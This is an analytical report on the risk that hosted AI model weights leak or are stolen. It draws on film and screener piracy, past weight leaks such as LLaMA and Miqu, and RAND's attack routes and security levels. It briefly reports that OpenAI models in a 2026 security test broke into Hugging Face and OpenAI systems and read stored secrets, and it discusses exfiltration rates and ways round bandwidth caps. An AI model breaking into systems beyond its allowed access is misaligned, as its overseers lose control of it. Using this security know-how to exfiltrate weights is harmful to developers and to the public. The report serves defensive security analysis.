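Byers and colleagues counted everyone in the production and distribution chain except the final consumer as an insider, including critics, projectionists, factory workers and shop assistants. Only 12 percent of the samples carried a watermark or text marker, while 78 percent were of DVD quality, so the 77 percent figure probably depends heavily on discs that got out before their sale date. Byers and colleagues acknowledged that some of those discs may have come from ordinary customers whose local shop sold the disc early.

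Errors in the data could raise or lower the insiders' share. The index tended to leave out poor copies, which would exclude many audience camcorder recordings and inflate that share. But pirates could cut out a studio's markings, and the index often listed films late, which would make some insider leaks look like outsiders' work. The study is fairly convincing evidence that films leaked before the public could buy them on disc, but weaker evidence that studios' own employees were responsible.

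The timing of the leaks is more useful for thinking about hosted models. Only 7 of the 312 films appeared on the index before they reached cinemas, but 163 appeared before their DVD release. So studios kept most films off the index during production, when relatively few people had access, but lost control of many once copies went out to cinemas, awards judges and DVD factories.

Seven is almost certainly an undercount. The MPAA, the studios' trade association, attributed 28 early leaks between May 2002 and March 2003 to camcorders at pre-release screenings. The index would have missed many of these because it was slow and excluded bad recordings.

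Demand mattered too. Universal's films averaged $76 million at the box office, and 15 of its 18 were on the index. Sony Pictures Classics' films averaged about $3 million, and none of its seven were on the index. Fox Searchlight was an exception, since its films averaged only $19 million but six of its eight leaked. Still, some films may have stayed off the index because few pirates wanted them, much as the PlayStation 3 was safe while hobbyists were content with it.

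Some studios tried to reduce the number of people who saw a film early. Sony banned test screenings of *Men in Black 2* over its director's objections, and the film did not appear on the index until 126 days after its release. For two other films, Disney sent awards voters videotapes instead of DVDs. The tapes don't seem to have leaked widely, but copies of both films still got out about a month before the DVDs went on sale, apparently from DVD production or distribution.

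### Twenty years of Oscar screeners

Andy Baio keeps the longest record of this kind, which tracks pirated copies of Oscar-nominated films. He separates leaks of "screeners", the advance copies that studios send to awards voters, from leaks of other good-quality copies.

Screeners accounted for 89 percent of the leaks in 2003 and 2004, according to Techdirt's *Analysis Of Pirated Oscar Movies Shows They're Almost All Available… In HD*. By 2015 their share had fallen to 33 percent. In 2022 only three screeners had leaked by a few weeks before the ceremony, and TorrentFreak's *Oscar Contenders Get Piracy Boost from ‘Best Picture’ Nominations* (2024) reports that screener leaks had since stopped.

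Leaked screeners became rare, but the nominated films were as easy to find as ever. In 2015 pirates had 34 of the 36 nominated films. TorrentFreak's *Pirated Oscar Screeners Have Become a Rare Breed* reports that good copies of every nominee were available before the 2021 ceremony, and that 88 percent of the 2022 nominees had already leaked when it published that year's figures.

TorrentFreak partly credits better security for the decline in screener leaks, but thinks streaming and shorter gaps between releases probably mattered more. Pirates can generally copy a film the day it starts streaming, so they have little reason to look for a screener. Similarly, fewer people would bother to steal a hosted model's weights if an open-weight model of equal ability were available, but the hosted model's developer would no longer control who had the capability.

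A few people can also have a large effect on these figures. TorrentFreak's *All Oscar Contenders Leaked on Pirate Sites, Again* (2018) notes that leaked films reach millions of viewers but tend to come from a small circle, and that one group, Hive-CM8, had an enormous effect on the numbers. Twenty leaked films may therefore result from one security failure, just as one new method broke dozens of Denuvo games.

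### Services that outsiders rebuilt

Outsiders have sometimes reproduced an online service without stealing anything. Nintendo Network let owners of Nintendo's 3DS and Wii U consoles play together online. In early 2018, volunteers began writing a replacement called Pretendo. They asked players to record the data passing between their consoles and Nintendo's servers, used the recordings to work out how the servers behaved, and wrote software that did the same.

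The volunteers released a public test version in November 2023, more than five years after they started. Nintendo closed the official service in April 2024. Even perfect security around Nintendo's server code would not have stopped the volunteers, because the consoles had to exchange data with the servers to work.

An AI developer faces the same difficulty when competitors use distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, since a model is of no use to customers unless it answers them. Pretendo's five years may not be a good guide to how long distillation takes, because the volunteers had to work out by hand how each feature of the service behaved, whereas distillation is largely automatic.

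### Why access matters so much

In many of these cases, the material leaked through a partner, as the Windows code did through Mainsoft. Hackers stole ten unreleased episodes of Netflix's *Orange Is the New Black* by breaking into a production vendor that served several major studios, according to the American Bar Association. An early version of the film *The Hulk* appeared online two weeks before its cinema release because an employee of an advertising firm gave a tape to a friend, who passed it to the man who posted it.

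Even military secrets have been stolen this way. *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* is a February 2024 talk by the head of Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies the misuse of AI. It describes how China's hackers obtained plans for the American F-35 fighter by breaking into some of the less secure companies on the project and using that access to reach others.

Each extra person or partner who holds a copy makes a leak more likely. Suppose that every holder has a 1 percent chance of losing or leaking their copy in a given year, independently of the others. The chance of at least one leak that year is then about 5 percent with five holders and about 63 percent with 100. This is only an illustration, because people differ a great deal and one break-in can expose many of them at once. But it suggests that a developer can gain more by keeping copies away from most of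 its staff than by asking all of them to be careful.

Byers and colleagues were fairly optimistic about controlling insiders, who are far fewer than members of the public and have jobs to lose. Studios can also mark each copy. The person who pirated *The Hulk* blacked out the security tags, but the studio reportedly identified the source from what remained.

Outside intruders have less to lose, and catching them does not always stop them. Zammis Clark, a British security researcher, stole nearly 43,000 files from Microsoft in 2017 and shared his access with other hackers. He received bail with no limits on his computer use and went on to break into Nintendo, according to Game Informer's *Hacker Steals 43,000 Files From Microsoft And Nintendo, Narrowly Avoids Prison* (2019). Ryan Hernandez, who also broke into Nintendo, promised FBI agents in October 2017 that he would stop but was back in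 the company's servers by June 2018, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

Intruders do not always need advanced techniques. The Palisade talk describes how Lapsus$, a loosely organised group that included teenagers, stole Nvidia source code and 71,000 employees' usernames and passwords in 2022. The group got in by deceiving people, then moved through the company's network without using any previously unknown software flaw. It also took source code from Microsoft. A 2014 hack of Sony Pictures led to the leak of five films, which Tribbey (2015), in *Awards Screeners on Disc ‘Alive and Well’ (CDSA)*, called unprecedented for the industry.

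Companies can expose their own secrets by mistake, without any attacker, and may do so repeatedly. Five days before the Claude Code leak, a configuration error at Anthropic exposed about 3,000 unpublished files, including details of its unreleased Mythos model, according to BeyondMachines. The site also reports that outside analysts found a similar source map in a February 2025 version of Claude Code. Neither incident involved weights, but a company that often publishes software has many chances to include the wrong file.

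### Why a list of leaks does not give a rate

The leaks above can't be used to calculate a leak rate because the list includes only companies that lost something. That would also require knowing how many companies held comparable secrets, and for how long, without losing them.

The leak rate depends heavily on how many companies had code worth stealing, and that number is missing. Suppose a researcher finds ten serious leaks over ten years. If 20 companies had such code, they had 200 company-years of exposure between them, and the rate was 5 percent a year. If 2,000 companies did, the rate was 0.05 percent a year. The number of companies is hard to establish because news outlets rarely report that a company has kept its code secret for another year.

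The film studies avoid this problem because they start from a list of films. Byers and colleagues found 183 of their 312 films on the index and did not find the other 129. But studios eventually send every film to cinemas and shops, so the overall rate of 59 percent is weak evidence about a file that its owner never intends to release. The seven films that appeared before their cinema release are a closer comparison, although studios were showing films to critics and test audiences even at that stage.

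Researchers would also have to decide what counts as a leak. The 2020 Windows archive contained material from earlier leaks, and the Nintendo files came out in batches over more than a year, so they could count as one leak or ten. Without a minimum size, a company that lost a few old files would count the same as one that lost its whole product.

Finally, spies usually keep their thefts secret, so many never reach the list. The Palisade talk argues that most attacks by states go undetected. Its evidence is leaked records from the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, which name many targets whose breaches never became public. The records cover one unusually capable agency, so they can't show how often other states succeed, but they suggest that public lists are least complete for the attackers most able to steal a model.

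## Which AI model weights have leaked so far?

The main known leaks of AI model weights involved an image model from NovelAI in 2022, Meta's LLaMA in 2023, and a model from the French company Mistral that appeared online in January 2024 under the name "Miqu". As of early December 2026, there is no public report of anyone stealing a leading model's weights from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Of the three developers, only NovelAI had kept its model entirely on its own servers. Mistral had given copies to some customers, and Meta had offered LLaMA as a gated download. Two other gated models, Meta's OPT-175B and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3, went longer without a known leak.

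| Model | Who held the weights | How they got out | How long they stayed private |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI's image model | The developer | Intrusion | Less than two months after launch |
| "Miqu" | Mistral and a few customers | A customer's employee | Unclear, but Mistral called the model old |
| LLaMA | Meta and approved researchers | A 4chan user posted a link | About a week |
| OPT-175B | Meta and approved researchers | No known leak | At least eight months, to January 2023 |
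| AlphaFold 3 | Google DeepMind and approved researchers | No known leak | At least two months, to January 2025 |

### NovelAI's stolen image model

NovelAI is a subscription service that generates stories and pictures. Its owner, Anlatan, launched the image generator on 3 October 2022, when the company was 16 months old. Soon afterwards, an intruder stole the image generator's weights and some of the company's source code, and the files spread through 4chan.

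Anlatan responded with copyright complaints and was still filing them eight weeks after the launch. On 30 November it asked GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to remove a project that linked to the leaked files and contained part of Anlatan's server software. The notice, which GitHub (2022) published, also lists the addresses of 23 more copies that other users had made. Anlatan also wrote that it had caught the same user distributing its model and code once before.

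The project's name included "lowvram", short for low video memory, so someone had apparently adapted the model to run on cheaper graphics cards. This was probably fairly easy, because NovelAI had built the model on Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open-weight image model that hobbyists already had software to run.

NovelAI eventually published the weights of what it called its "oldest anime model", apparently in August 2024. According to its description of the release, the weights were for research and personal use. This was probably the model that had leaked, or a close relative. By then the company was selling access to newer models, so publishing an old one did its business little harm.

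The NovelAI theft shows that hosting alone doesn't keep weights safe. It is the closest precedent for the theft of a leading hosted model, though not a very close one. NovelAI was a young company with a small product and probably had much weaker security than OpenAI or Google has, and anyone with a decent home computer could use the stolen weights.

### The Mistral model that a customer's employee leaked

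When Miqu appeared, nobody outside Mistral and its customers knew for certain where it had come from. Some users suspected that Mistral had leaked it on purpose, because the company was known for releasing models with little notice. According to VentureBeat, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, then said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked an old model.

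The leaked copy was quantised, meaning that someone had rounded its weights to make the file smaller, which usually makes a model less accurate. In early tests by users, it still matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's strongest open-weight model at the time, and on one benchmark only GPT-4 scored higher, according to The Decoder. So a thief may not need the original, unrounded weights to get most of a model's value.

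Mensch called the model old because Mistral had retrained it from Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few customers. But in some of the users' tests, Miqu beat Mistral Medium, a stronger model that Mistral hadn't released for download. The leak therefore gave the public something Mistral could still charge for.

The copy also carried a watermark, which may have helped Mistral trace the leak to a customer but could not undo it. Mistral could only confirm the leak and rely on its newer models.

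### How LLaMA got out in a week

Meta began taking applications for LLaMA on 24 February 2023. It offered the weights to researchers at institutions, government agencies and nongovernmental organisations who agreed not to use them commercially. About a week later, a 4chan user posted a link to the complete package, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

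The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who have a file send pieces of it directly to people who want it. Users also put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, and Meta filed takedown requests. Those requests could get copies removed from websites, but BitTorrent has no central server from which to delete the file.

LLaMA came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights, and people quickly got it running on hardware they already had. One user ran the largest version on a single Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip. The programmer Simon Willison ran the 13-billion-weight version on a MacBook. Researchers at Stanford trained a version called Alpaca to follow instructions. They held back its weights while they discussed releasing them with Meta, though anonymous users were already sharing the original LLaMA weights freely.

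Some of the misuse didn't depend on the leak. Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, turned LLaMA into a chatbot that people prompted to produce hate speech. Ortega said he had downloaded the model legitimately. If so, Meta had approved his access, and preventing leaks would not have stopped him.

Meta released Llama 2, LLaMA's successor, for general download in July 2023, perhaps partly because the leak had left it little to protect. It also had commercial reasons to want developers to use its models.

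A similar leak had happened on a smaller scale with Stable Diffusion. Its developer, Stability AI, planned to publish the weights in August 2022, but they reportedly reached 4chan before the release date, and users made pornographic fakes of celebrities with them, according to the AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn*. Stability AI released the weights publicly within days, so the leak mostly hastened a loss of control that the developer had already chosen.

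### Why some gated models lasted longer

OPT-175B is the best comparison for LLaMA because Meta released both language models in much the same way, less than a year apart. It announced OPT-175B first, in May 2022, and gave the weights to researchers who applied. In the Metaculus forecasting question *Will the weights of the 175B parameter model be made publicly available* (2022), 57 people estimated the chance that the weights would become public through a leak or hack by the start of 2023. Their median estimate was 1 percent, and the question resolved "no".

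Size is one likely reason hobbyists spread LLaMA but not OPT-175B. At two bytes per weight, OPT-175B takes up about 350 gigabytes, while the largest version of LLaMA takes up about 130 and the smallest about 14, which is small enough for an ordinary laptop. Few of the hobbyists who spread LLaMA could have run OPT-175B even if they'd had it.

LLaMA was also more attractive than OPT-175B. Meta had built OPT-175B to roughly match OpenAI's GPT-3, while LLaMA beat GPT-3 on all 20 of the tasks that *Runaway LLaMA* mentions. Meta had published smaller OPT models openly, so people who just wanted to experiment had an easy alternative. OpenAI launched ChatGPT only a month before the Metaculus question closed, and by the time Meta opened applications for LLaMA, far more people wanted a language model of their own.

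AlphaFold 3 suggests that size isn't the whole explanation. It predicts the structures of proteins and other biological molecules, and runs on a single data-centre chip. Google DeepMind announced it in May 2024 and began offering the weights that November to applicants it approved, usually within two or three business days. Its terms let recipients share the weights only within their own organisations.

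After the LLaMA leak, users of the prediction market Manifold bet on whether AlphaFold 3's weights would leak too. The market *Will AlphaFold 3 weights be leaked by 2025-01-31?* was still open in January 2025, so no leak had come to light in the first two months. Traders then put the chance of a leak by the end of the month at 11 percent, but very few people had traded, so the figure means little.

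AlphaFold 3's users are mostly biologists, and many of them could get what they needed by filling in a form or using Google DeepMind's free website. Like the hobbyists who could still run Linux on their PlayStation 3, they had little reason to break the rules, and they had jobs and grants to lose if they did. In the same month that AlphaFold 3's weights became available, researchers at MIT released Boltz-1, an open model with similar abilities, which made a leak even less valuable.

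The number of recipients probably matters too, but we can't tell whether LLaMA leaked faster because Meta approved more applicants without knowing how many people received each model. Demand and ease of use fit the five cases best, though that is too few to settle the question.

For a leading hosted model, these factors conflict. Demand would be enormous, but hobbyists would struggle to use the file. A large company or a government could run it without much trouble, but they are also the thieves least likely to release it publicly.

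### What outsiders have taken from the leading developers

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each lost confidential material, but the publicly known cases involved messages, source code or documents, not the weights of a leading model.

In early 2023, a hacker got into an internal OpenAI forum and took details of employees' discussions about the company's technology. The New York Times, which revealed the intrusion in July 2024, reported that the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and kept its models. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reports that researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used Claude to break into OpenAI in September 2026 and reached some of its private code. They were doing security testing, so the break-in shows that a way in existed but not that a criminal had used it.

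Anthropic's best-known loss is the source code of Claude Code, which it published by accident in March 2026. The company had more than 8,000 copies and adaptations removed from GitHub, but one programmer used AI tools to rewrite the code in other programming languages, which kept it available, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times*. Some coverage, including Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), also called the unauthorised use of Claude Mythos a "leak", though that is a different kind of loss.

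Smaller hosted services have had similar losses. A hacker exposed source code and customer data from the music generator Suno, according to the OECD's *Suno AI Exposed for Scraping Copyrighted Music and User Data Breach* (2026). The OECD's summary doesn't mention weights. The intruder at Fireworks AI accessed incomplete models that belonged to the company's customers.

### The theft of Google's chip and data-centre secrets

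Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019, committed the most fully documented theft from a leading developer. Between May 2022 and April 2023, he copied more than two thousand pages of confidential documents to a personal account on Google's cloud service. He downloaded them to his computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned.

The documents described the hardware and software that Google uses to train and run large models. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, they covered Google's custom AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work together. The department does not list model weights among the stolen secrets.

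While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of a Chinese startup and then founded his own company. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. The stolen documents could help a rival train its own models sooner, but they would not let anyone run Google's existing models.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions because prosecutors hadn't shown that Ding knew or intended that the thefts would benefit China's government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The judge noted that prosecutors had shown no sign at trial that any of Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government (MLex, *Former Google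 engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge*, 2026).

The trade-secret convictions stood. Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison and is appealing (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). In October the US government sanctioned five Chinese entities that it linked to the thefts, including Ding's company and the investment firm MiraclePlus, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026).

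Ding, an insider with business ambitions, carried out the thefts, and the court found no proof that he meant to help a state. Even so, nearly two years passed between the first thefts and his indictment in March 2024.

### Why a state's theft could stay secret

NovelAI's model, LLaMA and Miqu all spread through 4chan, which is largely why the public knows about these leaks. The people who posted the files wanted others to have them, whereas a state that stole a leading model would gain nothing by announcing the theft.

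The public would then hear about the theft only if someone detected it and chose to disclose it. OpenAI told its employees about the forum intrusion in April 2023, but outsiders did not learn of it for another 15 months. A theft of weights by a state may never become public, because a government that discovers it may keep quiet to protect its sources and can rarely put a foreign intelligence officer on trial.

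The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews had found OpenAI and Anthropic highly vulnerable to hackers working for governments. As summarised in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), the report describes the theft of weights as a danger but does not describe an actual theft. If someone had posted a leading model's weights on the open internet, users would almost certainly have noticed, as they did with Miqu. The lack of any public report is much weaker evidence that no government has a copy.

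## How hard is it to steal weights from a server?

Public reports can't show whether a government has stolen a leading model, but the defences around these models give some idea of who could steal one. Copy protection usually fails within about a year under determined attack. A company that hosts an AI model has some of the same problems as a game publisher, but it also has advantages that no publisher has.

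### How a server differs from a disc

| | Copy-protected game or film | Hosted model's weights | Who benefits from the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where is the file? | In customers' homes | In the data centres of the developer and its partners | Host |
| How long can an attacker experiment? | Indefinitely, in private | Until someone notices | Host |
| How large is the file? | Small enough for customers to download | Up to terabytes | Host |
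| What does it take to run a copy? | A console or home computer | Many data-centre chips | Host |
| When can the defences change? | Mostly with new releases | Any day | Host |
| Who wants a copy? | Pirates and hobbyists | Criminals, rival companies and governments | Attacker |
| What does a thief save? | The price of a game or film | The cost of training a leading model | Attacker |
| Does the machine have to decrypt the file to use it? | Yes | Yes | Neither |
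| How many copies does a thief need? | One | One | Neither |

The host's biggest advantage is that an attacker starts without the file. Someone cracking a game's copy protection can buy the game and fail many times without the publisher finding out. Someone attacking a server has to get in, find the weights and copy them out, and any failed attempt may alert the host. The host can also replace keys, update its servers or move the weights within a day.

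Running a stolen model costs far less than training one. Sella Nevo, a security researcher at the American research organisation RAND, compared the two costs in the interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $78 million, and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million. A thief with the weights of such a model could generate 1,000 tokens, about 750 words, for less than half a cent.

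Attackers with that much to gain can assign far more people than the one or two crackers who worked on Denuvo. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) cites testimony in which the FBI's director implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers. Governments can also stockpile software flaws that nobody else knows about. According to Nevo, Chinese rules require researchers and companies with a presence in China to report any flaws they find to the government, which passes them on to its hackers.

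Nevo gives the SolarWinds hack, which began in 2019, as an example of what a state can do. Hackers who probably worked for Russia's foreign intelligence service tampered with updates from SolarWinds, a software supplier. About 18,000 organisations installed the altered updates, and the hackers chose more than 200 of these organisations, including Microsoft and the Pentagon, to exploit further. They were inside these networks for about 14 months before anyone caught them. Even an AI developer that guards its own systems well could let an intruder in by installing an altered update from a supplier.

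Hosting also shares some of the weaknesses of copy protection. The chips have to decrypt the weights to answer a request, as a disc player has to decrypt a film. A popular model needs copies in many data centres, including some that partners run, and a thief has to reach only one of them. RAND warns that a poorly protected extra copy of the weights can defeat an otherwise secure system. Thiergart (2025) said in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, that researchers at AI companies sometimes still had such copies on their laptops.

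### How long it takes to copy the file

RAND described the weights of leading models in 2024 as reaching terabytes. If a model takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, the number of seconds needed to copy it is 16 trillion divided by the connection's speed in bits per second.

| Connection speed | Time to copy 2 terabytes |
|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 4.4 hours |
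| 100 megabits per second | 1.9 days |
| 1 megabit per second | 6 months |

Large data centres have very fast connections, so the size of the weights file offers little protection unless the host caps the rate at which data can leave. The cap can be low because text takes up little space. A group of servers that sends customers a million tokens per second, at about 4 bytes each, needs only about 32 megabits per second.

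A thief who took over that whole allowance would need almost six days, and customers would stop getting answers. Using only 1 percent of it to try to avoid notice would take 19 months, by which time the model would probably be out of date.

Rounding the weights from two bytes each to half a byte would cut the 19 months to less than five, and the Miqu leak suggests that a rounded copy keeps much of its value. A cap also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a disk, and developers need some fast connections to send new models to their data centres.

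The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about caps. Some considered them extremely useful and thought a host could impose them without much inconvenience. Others thought they were ineffective and would severely hamper legitimate work.

### RAND's 38 attack routes

RAND interviewed more than 30 experts from national security agencies, AI companies and the security industry. It identified 38 ways to attack a developer's weights and sorted them into nine categories:

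- running unauthorised code, usually by exploiting a software flaw
- stealing or guessing passwords and other credentials
- undermining the system that checks those credentials
- going around the main defences, for example by finding a less secure copy
- exploiting AI software, or copying the model through its answers
- reaching isolated networks, tapping connections or picking up signals that machines give off
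- getting physical access, by anything from a planted device to a military takeover
- attacking suppliers
- bribing, blackmailing or planting employees

Attackers have already used the vast majority of these routes against real targets, and some are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a computer.

RAND also asked the experts to rate, from 1 to 5, how feasible each route was for five classes of attacker. Eight of the 38 routes were probably out of reach for the three weaker classes but feasible for at least one of the two strongest, which are mainly state hackers. A company that has dealt only with criminals may therefore never have had to defend against these eight routes.

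Each of these scores estimates whether a single operation could complete one useful step against a company with basic security. The scores are not probabilities of theft, because a real theft may take several steps against better defences, and a determined attacker can try many times.

RAND suspects that its scores understate the threat from states. Many of the national security experts it spoke to said that most of the advanced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

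### What the five security levels demand

RAND defined a security level for each class of attacker, from SL1 to SL5. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Whom it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Login with more than a password, regular software updates, access only for those who need it |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights on servers only, logs of all sensitive activity, guarded data centres, outside security tests |
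| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Access to weights only through restricted software, approval by several people, an insider-threat programme, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers, who can each run more than 100 a year | Isolated storage, caps on outgoing data built into hardware, protection for weights in use, four independent layers |
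| SL5 | Most of the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | Storage on a completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, mathematically verified hardware, eight independent layers |

The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but not about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Some also insisted that a few dozen people at most should have access to the weights, while others considered cutting access that far unnecessary or unworkable.

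In 2024 RAND wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible". One obstacle is that SL5 requires isolation, while a hosted model has to exchange data with its customers. RAND exempts weights in commercial use from complete isolation and calls for new hardware to protect them. Thiergart's talk left open whether a model could answer customers under SL5. A developer could make its weights much safer by keeping them off any connected network, but then it couldn't offer hosted access.

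### Protecting weights while a chip uses them

Ordinary encryption protects weights in storage and while moving between data centres, but not while a chip is using them. Confidential computing aims to protect them during use as well. The weights stay encrypted until the chip provides signed evidence that it is genuine and running approved software. A separate system then releases the key, and the chip decrypts the weights in a protected area that other programs, and even the machine's administrators, can't read.

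With confidential computing, an intruder who took over the rest of the server would still not have the weights. The experts in RAND's study overwhelmingly supported it as a next step, although RAND judged in mid-2024 that it wasn't yet ready for routine use.

Like copy protection, this method relies on a secret inside a chip, so someone with physical access to the machine can try to extract it. In 2025, academic researchers published several physical attacks, including Battering RAM and TEE.fail, that defeated it on common server processors with inexpensive equipment. Chipmakers generally don't promise to protect against physical tampering.

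Confidential computing helps more against a remote hacker than against a technician at a partner's data centre. But a host can restrict physical access to its chips, which a film publisher can't do with its customers' disc players.

### How well developers protect their weights

The nonprofit METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 AI developers and lists weight security among the elements they share. Outsiders can rarely check how well developers carry out these policies, because a detailed account of the defences would also help attackers.

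Anthropic has published more detail than most AI developers about how it protects its weights. In May 2025 it introduced its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, designed mainly to stop attackers other than states. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these measures, including limits on outgoing data and a requirement that two people approve access to the weights.

Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 lists ten security controls but redacts its caveats on six of them, according to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic wrote that the controls are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders or states that exploit newly discovered software flaws, and that no leading developer, including itself, could currently stop them. So Anthropic's ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3, which is supposed to cover insiders.

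Outside estimates suggest some progress. In May 2025 Thiergart thought most leading developers were just finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with some at a much lower level. A 2026 essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, puts leading developers broadly at SL3. It credits Anthropic with at least one SL4 measure, allowing only approved programs to run, and with partial progress on another, capping outgoing data. Anthropic enforces the cap through its network, but SL4 requires it to be in the hardware. Both estimates are informal judgements, not audits, so the apparent gain of about one level in a year may partly reflect different assessors.

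Anthropic says it aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft, but security reviews reported by the Financial Times in December 2026 found Anthropic and OpenAI highly vulnerable to state hackers. These could be compatible, since most attackers are not states. The essay's criticism is harder to reconcile with that goal, because it argues that Anthropic's security blunders in the spring of 2026, including the Claude Code leak, show a low baseline. These were failures of routine care, which even SL2 requires.

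Anthropic has also changed what it promises. An earlier version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* committed it to pausing development if it couldn't put the required protections in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new biological weapons, or dramatically speed up AI research, it recommends security roughly in line with SL4 across the industry, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following that recommendation on its own.

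Anthropic's reason is that a developer that pauses alone may fall behind less careful rivals. The argument has some merit for theft, because if several developers have equally capable models, a state can steal from the least secure one. SL4 at a single company would then do little to stop the state from getting the capability. The argument is much weaker for a developer with a clear lead, because a thief can't get an equally capable model anywhere else.

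Anthropic aims to complete most of a long list of security improvements by July 2027. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype to measure how much isolation would slow its work and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. It had done less on the corresponding physical security.

Reaching SL5 will probably take longer. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first draft of the requirements in *SL5 Standard for AI Security* and warned that developers must start now to meet them by 2028 or 2029. The Institute for Security and Technology predicts in *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* that, on the current path, AI will probably automate AI research before any developer reaches SL5.

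*Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends starting with the models that companies use only internally. These may be more capable than the public versions and may lack their safety features. They don't have to serve outside customers, so they should also be easier to isolate.

### Why the job is getting harder

A host can change its defences every day, but attackers can change their methods just as often. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way to exploit it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. A host that updates its servers once a week could have been fairly safe in 2022 but could now be exposed for days at a time. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo also expects AI models to make attackers with modest resources more dangerous.

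Anthropic's risk report gives two other reasons for pessimism. Developers are adding data centres from several providers, some with weaker security than others. Theft also becomes more attractive as developers close off easier ways to get a model's abilities, for example by checking customers' identities or making distillation harder.

AI models can also be the intruders. In July 2026, OpenAI models in a security test broke into Hugging Face and OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets, according to Axios (*OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). OpenAI says it has since tightened access to its weights (*The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). In early September, 14 forecasters on Metaculus gave a 7 percent chance of confirmation before 2027 that the models had taken any weights (*Will it be confirmed before 2027 that the "swarm"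 in the July*).

### Why know-how is harder to guard than weights

A developer also has to protect the techniques and design choices its staff use to build models. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's earlier work to this knowledge in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. They found 44 attack routes, again in nine categories, and proposed five security levels to match the same classes of attacker.

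Weights are a single very large file, but know-how is spread across code, documents, messages, experiments and people's memories. Someone can pass on an important idea in a few lines of code or a short conversation. Caps on outgoing data can't stop leaks that small. At 1 megabit per second, a 10-kilobyte page of notes takes less than a tenth of a second to copy, while the 2-terabyte model takes six months.

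Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing up knowledge so that each person has only the part they need. At the lower levels, this mostly means extending ordinary business security. At the top two levels, it could mean isolated buildings, intensive background checks, and restrictions on remote work and travel.

Those restrictions would hamper research that depends on people sharing ideas. Thiergart argued that the extreme separation common in secret government programmes would make AI companies prohibitively unproductive. She also pointed out that American security clearances take too long for the industry and that many of its technical staff are not US citizens.

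Know-how is less immediately useful to a thief than weights, because a rival still needs data, chips and skilled staff to train a model. Linwei Ding's startup would have needed all three even with Google's documents. But a well-funded competitor may already have them, and an employee who changes jobs can bring it the know-how it lacks without copying any files.

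## Can past leaks be turned into a probability for hosted models?

Security assessments indicate which attackers could probably steal a leading model's weights, but not how likely anyone is to succeed in the next few years. Insurers and engineers usually estimate such chances from a base rate, how often an event happened in comparable past cases. For hosted models, the estimate depends heavily on which cases count as comparable.

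### Four reference classes

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek explains that an event can be classified in different ways, and its probability can change with the classification. He argues that the problem affects several interpretations of probability, including the one that treats it as a personal degree of belief, although many think it affects only those who define probability as a frequency. Asking experts for their judgement instead of counting cases therefore doesn't avoid the problem, because the experts also have to decide what a hosted model resembles.

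The table below shows the number of leaks in each class divided by the total time at risk. A lab-year is one developer keeping a leading model hosted for one year.

| Reference class | Record | Leaks per year at risk | Chance of a leak within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locked consoles and similar devices | 12 breaks in about 8.4 device-years | 1.4 | 76% |
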